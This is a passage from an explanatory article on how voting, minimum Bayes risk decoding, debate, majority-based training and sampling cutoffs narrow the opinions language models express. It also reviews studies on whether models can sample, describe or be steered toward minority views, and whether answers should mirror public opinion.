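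Oh and Lee propose a stricter method, which picked a majority reply 93 percent of the time. They train a few extra tokens to summarize each reply as a list of numbers, and the method then selects the reply most similar to the others. Their formula deliberately reduces the influence of outliers. Most outliers in mathematics are mistakes, but a minority view on a contested question would look like an outlier too.

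A developer can also apply the vote while the model is still writing. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, sample five versions of the next sentence, keep the one whose words appear most often in the others, and continue from there. In summaries of one set of news articles, human judges found no error in 74.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 69.0 percent under beam search. On another set, the two methods were almost equal, at 74.1 and 73.9 percent. In an essay about the minimum wage, the same method would probably drop an objection that only one of the five versions raised.

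### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

These methods resemble an older one, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects the reply with the lowest expected error. Given n sampled replies y(1), …, y(n) and a function G(y, y′) that measures how well reply y′ matches reply y, it returns the candidate y′ with the highest average

(1/n) Σ G(y(i), y′).

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that self-consistency is a special case of MBR decoding where G is 1 if two replies have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. A reply's average G is then its answer's share of the vote.

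In principle, the method should average scores over the replies that people would give. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) explains that the distribution of those replies is unknown, so the method uses the model's own probabilities instead. Even if those probabilities matched the true distribution, the method would not preserve the range of opinion. With exact matching and the true survey shares, the minimum wage has an average score of 0.55 and the next policy 0.20, so the method returns the minimum wage every time.

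A similarity measure that gives partial credit can favour a less common kind of reply. Suppose that four of ten sampled replies support a higher minimum wage, four oppose it and two give a balanced overview. Let the similarity G be 1 for replies of the same kind, 0 for replies on opposite sides, and 0.6 for an overview compared with either side. Averaged over all ten samples, G is 0.52 for each one-sided reply and 0.68 for each overview. The method therefore returns an overview, although only a fifth of the samples were overviews.

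The choice of G can therefore determine whether users receive the most popular side or a compromise between the sides. Bertsch and colleagues warn that the method inherits the biases of its similarity measure. In machine translation, for example, one common measure makes the method select shorter sentences, and another leads to more errors in names and numbers.

### The consensus game

A model can also disagree with itself when asked in two different ways. It may produce an answer readily but reject the same answer when asked whether it is correct. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, reconcile the two by treating them as players in a cooperative game:

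1. A coin flip tells the generator whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list.
3. The discriminator sees the answer, but not the coin, and guesses whether it was meant to be correct.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The players score highest when they agree on which answers count as correct, whether or not those answers are true. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they score just as well if both treat Nairobi as correct and Honolulu as incorrect. Jacob and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty with weight λ, which keeps each player close to the model's original probabilities. An algorithm then adjusts both players repeatedly until neither can gain much by changing, and the method returns the top-ranked answer.

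At that point, the generator's probabilities satisfy

π(y | v) ∝ π₀(y | v) · exp(D(v | y) / 2λ),

where π₀ is its original policy, v is "correct" or "incorrect", and D(v | y) is the probability that the discriminator guesses v on seeing answer y. The discriminator's probabilities have the same form. This is the formula for the optimal model in preference training, with λ in place of β and the other player's agreement in place of the raters' scores.

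Suppose both players start at 60/40 in favour of "raise the minimum wage" when the answer is meant to be correct, and at 40/60 when it is meant to be incorrect. With λ = 0.1, the value Jacob and colleagues used, each player ends up giving that answer a probability of 99.5 percent. If they start at 51/49, they still end above 99 percent. Anyone who read these final probabilities as confidence would think the model was nearly certain, although it began almost evenly divided.

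On questions with answer keys, the method often improved accuracy. It raised the score of LLaMA 13B, an early model from Meta, from 41.7 to 45.1 percent on a broad set of exam questions. The test closest to a question of values used 200 multiple-choice items on helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and it also had an answer key. The method raised the 7B model's score on this test from 59.3 to 71.5 percent, but with the 13B model it scored 61.1 percent, below the 69.2 percent the discriminator scored alone.

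### Debate among copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. After one or more rounds, the method returns the majority's answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues used three copies and two rounds in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). For a Qwen model with about 2 billion parameters, debate raised accuracy on school mathematics from 23 percent for a single reply to 50 percent. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another set of mathematics problems, debate lowered accuracy from 24 to 22 percent.

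Debate differs from voting because the final answers are no longer independent. If three copies of a model each choose one side 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, they start out divided two to one in 72 percent of debates. If the lone dissenter always gives way, the favoured side wins 65 percent of the time, as it would in a vote among three samples. But every debate then ends in unanimity, so the final answers don't show the initial disagreement. Samanta and colleagues tested only reasoning benchmarks, so how often dissenters would give way on an opinion question is unknown.

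Agreement among several companies' models would also be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources, because different models often make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Different models might still give more independent answers than copies of one model.

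### Majority answers as training targets

Voting over 40 samples takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one reply. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers could train a model on the winning answers, so that it gives them on the first attempt. This training changes the model's probabilities, unlike voting, which developers can stop using if they want to recover the minority's answers from the same model.

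Samanta and colleagues train models on the outcome of debates, without an answer key. One version rewards replies that match the majority's answer. Another uses DPO to train the model to prefer replies that reached the majority's answer over those that did not. On competition mathematics, the DPO version raised the accuracy of Llama 8B's single replies from 23 to 46 percent. They also cite two earlier methods that train on simple majority votes.

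The same training would turn a modest lean on a contested question into near certainty. Suppose a model supports a higher minimum wage in 60 percent of its replies, and the developer rewards each reply with 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds of supporting the increase are the original odds of 1.5 multiplied by exp(10), or about 33,000 to 1. With DPO, every comparison on this question favours the same side, so the formula predicts that every reply will support a higher minimum wage, whatever the value of β.

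Both versions also learn only from questions on which the model's answers differ. If all the copies agree, DPO has no dissenting reply to use in a comparison, and if all the sampled replies earn the same reward, the average update is zero. Differing answers to a mathematics problem indicate that the model has not mastered it, but on an opinion question they could reflect disagreement in its training text.

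Samanta and colleagues argue that when truth is ambiguous, "majority reasoning provides a normative anchor" and minority views add necessary variation. Their objectives, however, make minority replies less likely. The practical risk depends on which questions a developer includes in training. Olmo 3 kept nearly all of its variety on contested prompts after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, which suggests that majority training confined to mathematics might do little to reduce the variety of opinions. But the accuracy gains from debate training carried over to question sets outside the training data, so a tendency to converge might too.

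### Why temperature and cutoffs do not recover every valid answer

A developer might try to undo the narrowing by sampling more freely, usually with a higher temperature and a cutoff that removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and min-p keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability.

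*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tools fall short. It defines a model's validity as the total probability the model gives to valid replies. The model's diversity is exp(H)/|V|, where H is the entropy of its valid replies and |V| is the number of valid replies that exist. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If the four policies against inequality are the valid replies, the proportional model has a diversity of 0.80 and the concentrated model has 0.27.

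A cutoff works only if the model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones. To test this, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had the model complete the text after each of many possible next tokens, and another model judged the results. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so a strict cutoff removed many valid tokens and a loose one admitted invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

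The losses multiply over a long reply. If a cutoff keeps 80 percent of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 11 percent of the valid replies remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if a cutoff ensures that nearly all generated replies are valid, the share of valid replies still possible shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that have this trade-off.

The other obstacle is the shape of the distribution, which falls steeply at the top and has a long tail. Suppose two next tokens are valid, both rank above all invalid ones, and each token is r times as likely as the one before it. The invalid tokens then have a combined probability of r². To keep that at 1 percent, r must be 0.1, so one valid token is ten times as likely as the other. A higher temperature would bring their probabilities closer together but would also make invalid tokens more likely. In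 this simplified model, as the required validity approaches 100 percent, the upper limit on diversity halves with every step that has two valid tokens, falling to about one in a thousand after ten such steps.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models. When they asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile. To separate errors in ranking tokens from errors in placing the cutoff, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. At each step, they set the cutoff to keep as many tokens as were valid, without specifying which ones. With a suitable temperature, the answers were perfectly valid and diverse. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the ordinary cutoffs had failed because they kept too many or too few tokens.

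These results should be applied to opinion with care. The definition of diversity assumes that all valid replies are equally desirable, so the model that gives each policy 25 percent scores a perfect 1, although it is further from the survey than the proportional model. Someone must also decide which opinions are valid, but the judge in the experiments mainly checked grammar and sense. Finally, the proofs count replies rather than positions, so a model could lose 99 percent of the valid wordings and still argue both for and against a higher minimum wage, or keep thousands of wordings that all take the same side.

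## What a narrowed model can still describe or be told to say

A model that gives nearly every user the same answer to the income-inequality question may still contain much information about the other answers. Researchers cannot find this out from its default answer, which it gives when the prompt names no point of view, so they have to make other requests. They can ask what percentage of the public would choose each policy, which tests whether the model can describe the range of opinion. They can ask for the answer of one randomly chosen member of the public, repeat the request in many separate conversations and count the results, which tests whether it can sample from that range. They can also tell it to answer as a supporter of basic income would, which tests its steerability.

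The concentrated model could pass all of these tests or fail them all. If it passes, users can get another view by asking for it, but if it fails, no wording of the request will produce the minority's answers.

### Sampling a 70/30 split

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, began with a task where the correct shares were known. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to draw one letter per conversation, with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of B. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 conversations. When they swapped the two shares, it answered B in all 200. The stated shares affected only which letter the model always gave. Wagner and Abend's coin argument, that a good predictor always names the likelier outcome, does not justify these answers, because the model was told to draw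 a letter, not predict one.

Raising the temperature does not help, because the gap between the two letters is too large. Let g be the difference between their log probabilities, in nats. The odds of A against B are exp(g), and sampling at temperature t changes them to exp(g/t). To get a 70/30 split, t must satisfy

exp(g/t) = 0.7/0.3, so t = g / ln(0.7/0.3) = g / 0.847.

A gap of 14 nats needs a temperature of 16.5, and the 14.75-nat gap that Jang and colleagues measured on this target needs 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave A ahead by about 1,600 to 1 at the measured gap. A temperature of 17 would be useless anyway, because the same formula applies to every other token. A token 40 nats behind A practically never appears at a temperature of 1, but at 17 it would be about a tenth as likely as A, and there may be thousands of such tokens.

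When the prompt stated no shares, the gap was only 6.5 nats, so the instruction to give B 30 percent of the time made B much less likely.

Better prompts hardly helped. Jang and colleagues tried seven, which included telling the model how one-sided its earlier answers had been and showing it 20 example draws. Across five targets, the average TV distance was 0.52 with the plain prompt and between 0.43 and 0.52 with the others. One prompt gave the model an algorithm. For the 70/30 target, this amounts to writing down a random number between 0 and 1 and answering A if it is below 0.7. The model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the rule produced A every time. GPT-4o is generally a poor source of random numbers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of conversations.

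When the researchers instead asked for percentages, or for 20 draws in a single reply, the average distance fell to 0.03. But the prompt had already stated the target, so the model only had to repeat the numbers or write a list with the right proportions. Ten separate lists put their items in almost the same order, so the lists were not random. The model seems to plan each list as a whole, which also fits the success of Meister and colleagues' strings of 30 simulated answers. When the list had only one item, the model did as badly as in ordinary sampling.

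### Simulated respondents and described opinion

Survey questions are a better test of what a model can describe, because the prompt does not contain the result. Jang and colleagues used 100 OpinionQA questions, each with five ordered options, to compare two ways of estimating the public's answers with GPT-4o. One was to simulate 100 respondents by giving the model each person's race, sex, age, education, income and party and having it answer once per person. The other was to ask the model for the percentages in a single request.

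The simulated respondents' answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the Pew results, compared with 0.22 for the percentages the model gave when asked directly. Asking directly therefore produced less than half the error with a hundredth of the requests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' verbalized sampling, which uses much the same request, had a distance of 0.23.

The simulation failed because the model answered as if everyone with the same description were the same person. The researchers tested 100 pairs of question and simulated respondent, repeating each question 50 times. In 57 of the pairs, all 50 answers were identical. A real person might also answer consistently, but a description of six traits fits many people, who disagree with one another. Suppose every such group splits 60/40 in favour of a policy. Even if the model correctly identifies each group's majority answer,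 always giving that answer makes the simulated public unanimous, with a TV distance of 0.40 from the real public.

Choosing better respondents would not solve this. When the researchers copied the six traits from people who had actually answered each question, the distance was 0.48, not significantly different from 0.46. The simulation also didn't fail only where GPT-4o lacked information. Even on the 25 questions GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions had a smaller distance (0.34) than the simulated respondents (0.49).

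A distance of 0.22 is still a large error. The Pew results were also public before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have recalled some published figures. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's descriptions could be worse for populations outside the training data, and that nobody can check them where no survey exists.

Some applications need an answer from each simulated person, for example when the simulated people then talk to each other. For these, Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changes to spacing and punctuation, tested on a smaller set of questions, had no effect.

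Because shuffling alone can create spread, the researchers checked whether the new variation was meaningful. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was in the same direction as the real gap on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16, but a gain of three questions is weak evidence that the method represents the parties better. For two small open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the percentages that the same model had described, and ended closer to those than to an even split. Noise alone would not explain that movement.

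### Where the ability to sample declines

Jang and colleagues measured OLMo 2's average TV distance from five stated targets after each training stage to find out which kind of training causes the problem. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased the distance by about the same amount, and reinforcement learning increased it less. Because each stage builds on the one before, these figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would do on its own.

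More training does not by itself cause the loss. The Qwen2.5 base model had a distance of 0.203. Alibaba continued pretraining it on trillions more tokens to make a programming version, which had a distance of 0.168. The assistant made from the same base model had a distance of 0.540.

The base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the assistants received none, which weakens the comparison between them. A further experiment removed this weakness by using the same prompt throughout. The researchers took the difference between the weights of a base model and its tuned version, then added different proportions of it to the base model. Qwen2.5's distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125 percent. OLMo 2 showed the same trend after fine-tuning, though adding a quarter of the difference had no effect.

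The title's "cannot" is too strong for some models. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B sampled the 70/30 target almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model. Some of the failure also existed before post-training, since the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 all sampled poorly from the two more complicated targets.

Jang and colleagues also argue that models retain information about distributions after post-training. This held for Llama 3.1 8B on the artificial targets, which the assistant model described slightly better than the base model did. Some small models may still lose this information for opinions, since DPO lowered the smallest OLMo 2 model's score on SimBench.

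### Newer models and other tests

Jang and colleagues repeated the artificial tests on five models that were newer or from other companies. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, gave A in 77 percent of its answers to the 70/30 target. When picking a number from 1 to 100, it gave 59 different numbers in 200 conversations, and the most frequent came up only 11 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave A every time and always gave 47 as its number. All five models could list 20 draws in the right proportions, but most of their separate draws were far from the targets. GPT-5.4's results show that complete collapse is avoidable in assistants, but Jang and colleagues did not repeat the survey questions on these models.

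Poor sampling can also understate the largest share. Arabi and colleagues asked a small Qwen2.5 assistant to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68 percent. Yet the same model correctly stated the family and parameters of at least 90 percent of the target distributions in five of six common families. The larger models tested were no better at sampling. The best training-free method removed only 19 percent of the error.

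Research on simulated behaviour finds a similar gap, though not always a sharp one. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests based on behavioural science, most general-purpose models described human answers more accurately than they sampled them, but models that were good at one were usually good at the other. Centaur-70B, which was built to predict human behaviour, was an exception, ranking second in sampling and last in description. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares models' judgements about the direction of social effects with the effects that appear when the same models simulate people. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, scored 0.85 for its judgements and 0.45 for its simulations on a measure that falls when the direction is reversed.

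### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether a model can take up a view that its training disfavoured, which none of these results shows. They trained models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to take the other side. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

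The researchers trained 12 copies of each model, one for each side of six differences. They left all questions about work and family out of the training data to test whether a lean would spread to new topics. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies of Llama 3.1 chose the side they were trained to favour on 99 percent of the work and family questions. A model that learned to prefer predictability in education or leisure also preferred it at work, so it had learned a general lean rather than a set of separate answers.

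Disagreement in the data did little to stop the models from favouring one side unless the labels were almost evenly split. In RLHF with a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the models chose the favoured side on 92 percent of new questions when every label supported it, 93 percent when the researchers had reversed a random quarter of the labels, and 70 percent when they had reversed 45 percent. This happened because the reward models still scored the majority's side higher on at least 83 percent of questions in every case with a quarter of the labels reversed, but did not reliably pick out that side with 45 percent reversed.

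To test steerability, the researchers described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model that any answer inconsistent with it was wrong. They did this for both sides and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions, so a model that ignored the instructions would score zero. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 before training, after supervised fine-tuning towards one side, and after a second round of training described below.

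| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the favoured side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default agreement with the favoured side (1–7) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows the instruction (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default figures before training are balanced because the researchers average over copies trained in opposite directions.

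A model can have a one-sided default and still be steerable. DPO training made GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely one-sided at each of several penalty weights. With a strong penalty (β = 2), the model could still follow both instructions on more than 80 percent of questions, compared with fewer than 25 percent with a weak one (β = 0.05). Models that look equally narrow by default can therefore respond very differently when a user asks for another view.

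### Failing to recognize a view or refusing to express it

A model might fail to follow an instruction to answer as a collectivist because it cannot tell which answer is the collectivist one, or because its training makes it give the other answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they described a principle, showed the model the two answers and asked which one matched the principle, regardless of the model's own preference. If the model identified the right answers but did not give them when instructed to, they counted it as a "won't" failure.

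Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition fell along with steerability during training, and on most questions where the instructions failed, recognition failed too. The researchers then retrained the fully trained copies of Llama 3.1 on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, both recognition and steerability exceeded 90 percent. Most copies kept their one-sided default, but it weakened in some, falling to 35 percent in one.

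Several of the study's results count against the conclusion that one-sided training erases a model's understanding of the other side and that recognition training restores it. Before training, Llama 3.1 followed both instructions on 88 percent of questions but recognized both views on only 76 percent, so on at least 12 percent of questions it could be steered without passing the recognition test. Steering therefore does not always require what the test measures.

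The researchers also repeated the experiment with 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. These questions are closer to the disputes that matter here. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training raised both, steerability to 66 percent and recognition to 64 percent.

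Free text gives the clearest sign that the information remained. Near the end of one-sided training, the Llama copies followed both instructions on fewer than 1 percent of multiple-choice questions. When the same copies answered in their own words and the prompt told them to take the disfavoured side, their answers still leaned that way, averaging 4.9 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. A model that can argue for the collectivist answer must still represent what collectivism implies. The training used only multiple-choice questions, so much of what the copies learned may have been to pick one kind of option and disregard the rest of the prompt. Recognition questions would correct that habit, because their answers depend on the principle in the prompt. Dierking and colleagues caution that their recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be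 transfer between similar tasks.

A weaker KL penalty made RLHF models harder to steer in multiple choice, but the free-text results went the other way. In free text, models trained with the weaker penalty (β = 0.001) ended up more steerable, at 5.4, than those trained with the stronger one (β = 0.1), at 4.3.

Most of the multiple-choice figures depend on the probabilities of the letters A and B, which some of the trained models rarely produced. This does not change the result for supervised fine-tuning, since steerability was just as low in the six copies that kept at least 80 percent of their probability on the letters. The RLHF figures are less reliable, because the letters' combined probability averaged between 13 and 41 percent across the settings. Each configuration was also trained only once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

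### How the two studies fit together

GPT-4o could describe opinions that it failed to sample, while Dierking and colleagues' models often could not even match an answer to a described principle. Differences in training probably explain this. Each of their Llama copies was trained on a few hundred questions of one type, in which the same side was always right. A commercial assistant is trained on a wide mix of requests, many of which it can answer only by following instructions. GPT-4.1 mini had already had such training before the experiment and was highly steerable at the start.

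Deliberately one-sided training therefore shows what post-training can do, not what it has done to the assistants people use. There is some evidence of a milder loss in those assistants too. Dierking and colleagues cite research in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. Jang and colleagues' results with simulated respondents also suggest a loss. Naming a person's party changed GPT-4o's answers, but the difference between the parties went in the right direction on only 16 of 25 questions.

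Both studies found that narrowed models could retain information about other views, and that a different request or brief retraining could bring it out. Dierking and colleagues did not ask their models for percentages, though, so their results do not show whether one-sided training also distorts a model's description of public opinion. If it does, users would lose the easiest way to discover what the default answer leaves out, which is to ask what people think. Users can ask that without knowing the alternatives, but they cannot tell the model to defend a basic income if they have never heard of one.

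## Whether a model's answers should mirror the range of opinion

Someone who has never heard of a basic income can learn about it from a model only if the model brings it up. A developer could make this happen by letting the model recommend different policies to different users, or by having it describe several policies in every reply. Measuring the spread of a model's answers can't settle which approach to choose, because the choice depends on what people should want from a system that so many others also use.

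### Three proposals

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to represent people who disagree, and hold that each suits some uses.

Distributional pluralism means calibrating a model's answers to a population, and it is most clearly useful for simulating survey respondents. A researcher testing a questionnaire on a model before paying for a real survey needs about 10 percent of the simulated respondents to choose lower taxes if that is the share in the population. The test would be useless if every respondent listed all four policies.

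Overton pluralism means putting every reasonable answer into a single reply. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The case for it is strongest when users ask for advice. A model that gives only one of several reasonable answers may choose it arbitrarily or with a bias, and its confident tone can sway the user. A reply that sets out all the reasonable answers lets the user weigh them.

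To measure this, a researcher could survey people for their answers, group the answers by meaning and ask a second sample of people which ones are reasonable. A reply's recall is the share of the reasonable answers that it includes, and its precision is the share of its own answers that are reasonable. If the second sample judges four policies against inequality reasonable, a reply that describes three of them and adds one baseless idea scores 75 percent on both.

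Under steerable pluralism, a model adopts the view the user specifies. This serves people who already have a framework and want to think within it, such as a Catholic who asks what the Church's teaching implies or a student preparing one side of a debate. A model that can't leave its default view is of little use to people who don't share it. But a developer must decide which views the model should refuse to adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad labels, such as nationality or party, can produce stereotypes.

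### Why a widely used model might answer in proportion

The main argument for proportional answers is that a model reaches far more people than a single writer does. A columnist who always recommends a higher minimum wage is one of many commentators, but a model that recommends it to 990 of every thousand users could change public opinion. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models shifted their readers' beliefs.

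Suppose each year one person in ten adopts whatever answer the model gives, and everyone else keeps their opinion. If the concentrated model answers the income-inequality question, support for the minimum wage rises from 55 to 84 percent in ten years without any new argument or evidence. The proportional model leaves support at 55 percent. Real people are harder to persuade, but the concentrated model would still raise support if fewer people adopted its answer each year.

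The calculation is a stronger argument against one-sided answers than for proportional ones, because a balanced overview that left people's opinions unchanged would also keep support at 55 percent. A model that matches its answers to the latest survey gives every view the audience it already has, which protects a minority from being drowned out but does nothing to help a minority that is right.

The case for proportional answers is stronger when a model makes decisions, because a decision can't include every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues cite research finding that unfairness grows when many decision makers use the same algorithm. Suppose 60 percent of competent assessors would reject a job applicant and 40 percent would accept her, and ten employers use the same model, which decides independently each time. If it rejects her 99 percent of the time, the chance that at least one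 employer accepts her is about 10 percent. If it rejects her 60 percent of the time, as the assessors would, that chance is over 99 percent.

### One reply per user, chosen by chance

A proportional model preserves the range of views across the public, but each user hears about only one policy and gets no sign that other people would choose differently. Asking again helps slowly, since a user who has ten separate conversations still has only a 44 percent chance of seeing all four policies.

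Defenders can reply that people talk to each other, so someone who was told to favour the minimum wage will meet someone who was told to favour education. But they would discover the difference only if the subject came up, and neither would know that the model had picked its answer at random.

If a model's answers vary to mirror the range of opinion, two people in identical circumstances can get opposite advice for no reason that applies to either of them. Human advisers such as priests and financial planners also disagree, but people can choose one whose outlook they know and ask for the reasons behind it. They can't do this with a model whose answers support euthanasia in one conversation and oppose it in the next, because it has no stable outlook.

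A lottery can be a fair way to allocate something people can't share, such as a donated kidney, but people can share information, and a model can give everyone all four policies. Developers could make the model more predictable by fixing the draw for each user, which would meet the expectation, described by Dhingra, that replies stay consistent within one person's interactions. However, this would permanently assign each user a political outlook at random.

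### Whose opinions, and which mistakes

If a model's answers are to mirror the range of opinion, somebody has to choose the population, because the right proportions depend on it. Defenders of mirroring can fairly reply that every method favours somebody. Preference training already fits a model to its raters, usually with less public discussion than the choice of a survey would attract. The choice is therefore unavoidable, but it matters less when each reply gives an overview of the main views. In Durmus and colleagues' surveys, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians preferred a strong economy to a good democracy. If everyone else chose democracy, each answer has at least 17 percent support in both countries. A rule that every reply must include any view held by at least 10 percent of people would then produce the same two views for both countries.

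Popular errors are a more serious problem. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional model gives a common opinion more often even when it is harmful. They suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, but such a filter soon affects the output more than the survey does. If a developer removed the 10 percent of answers in Wagner and Abend's example that call the Earth flat, and rescaled the rest, the model would still tell one user in nine that it isn't sure. Removing that answer too would make the model always answer correctly, but the survey would then have no effect on what it says.

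Proportional answers therefore suit simulated surveys and some repeated decisions. For a person who asks a question and reads one reply, an overview seems better, or a particular view if they ask for one.

### What one aligned reply contains

Aligned models may already have moved toward covering a range of opinion within each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared five replies per question from the base model Llama 2 7B with five from its chat version. On 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model's replies averaged 37 words and the chat version's averaged 412. The chat version's replies to the same question were also more alike, with an average vocabulary overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the base model.

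Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the base and chat models' replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the chat model presented both sides far more often and varied its stance less from sample to sample. For 50 open-ended requests, they also used GPT-4 to assess how much of each base reply the chat model's reply covered. Base replies with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and the merging of several answers into one explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. The base model could produce similar replies when given examples and hints, so the ability to write such overviews did not come from alignment.

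This is good evidence that replies can vary less without giving the user less information. It is weaker evidence about disputes over values, partly because five samples usually miss a minority view. An answer that the base model gives 5 percent of the time appears in only 23 percent of sets of five. The label "both" also doesn't show whether a reply treats the two sides fairly or leaves out a third position. And GPT-4, itself an aligned model, judged which of the missing content was helpful. If it undervalues blunt or unusual moral arguments, the method would count their loss as an improvement.

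The controversial questions also mix different kinds of dispute. One is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A reply that presents both sides as equally plausible would count towards pluralism in this test, although it would be false balance. Finally, the main tests used a small model from 2023, so they don't show how well current assistants cover a debate.

### How models flatten public debate

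Kim and colleagues compared essays by people and by language models on the same contested questions. The human essays were 1,039 short ones from 195 debates on the *New York Times* website and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. The researchers collected 23,381 essays from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and used another model to extract each essay's main argument and supporting arguments.

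An argument counts as unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other in its group. Large groups have more chances of a match, so the researchers calculate the expected share of unique arguments in a random sample of m. If argument i has d(i) matches in a group of G arguments, its chance of being unique in a sample that includes it is

C(G − 1 − d(i), m − 1) / C(G − 1, m − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a group of nine, an argument with one match has a 50 percent chance of being unique in a sample of five. The measure is the average of this chance over all the arguments.

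| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments, same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Strong stance on yes-or-no questions | 76.1% | 63.4% |

The models in the table were not asked for variety. The pattern also held in six *Boston Review* forums since May 2025, where 84.0 percent of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models', so memorized debates can't fully explain the pattern.

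The 3.4 percent figure for models shows that different companies' models have much the same typical argument, not that each model has only one argument. For the main-argument comparison, Kim and colleagues reduced each model's samples to one representative argument and then compared the five models. If five proportional models answered the inequality question, all of them would have the minimum wage as their typical answer, so none would be unique. Answers from five people drawn from the same survey would be unique 25 percent of the time. The human writers were also invited contributors, and editors probably look for people who will disagree.

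The supporting arguments are better evidence of narrowing because the comparison holds the main argument fixed. The models often relied on general claims about research findings, while people more often named a particular case or measure, such as Hurricane Sandy or physically separated bicycle lanes.

Models can leave out arguments that people make, as in a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. One of the other writers argued that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, and another that religious purification is a search for the sacred. The models' moderate answer is itself a position, though it might look balanced, and readers would not learn about either of those arguments from it.

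Asking models directly for diverse essays helped only partly. Each model then covered 50 to 55 percent of the distinct main arguments people made in the *New York Times* debates. All five together covered 73.9 percent, including nearly every argument made by several people but only 67.8 percent of those made by one person. Even when the researchers gave a model each writer's main argument, background and tone in turn, only 18.4 percent of its supporting arguments were unique, less than half the human figure. A user who asks a model to argue for their own view may therefore still get standard reasons for it.

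Training could reinforce the pattern. Two reward models trained on human preferences favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in 66 to 75 percent of debates. Some arguments may be unique because they are weak, and a model that scored argument quality also favoured the common ones, in 62 to 64 percent of debates. Kim and colleagues measured variety, not quality, so their results don't show how many of the missing arguments readers needed.

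Only 9.4 percent of the models' essays on yes-or-no questions were neutral, whereas Lake and colleagues found frequent "both" replies. The two studies concern different uses, writing an opinion piece and answering a question, but together they suggest that an overview should include arguments people actually make, not just a mild case for each side. If every user receives the same overview, they all miss whatever it omits. If it leaves out basic income, none of the thousand users hear about it, whereas the proportional model would have told 150 of them.

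### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

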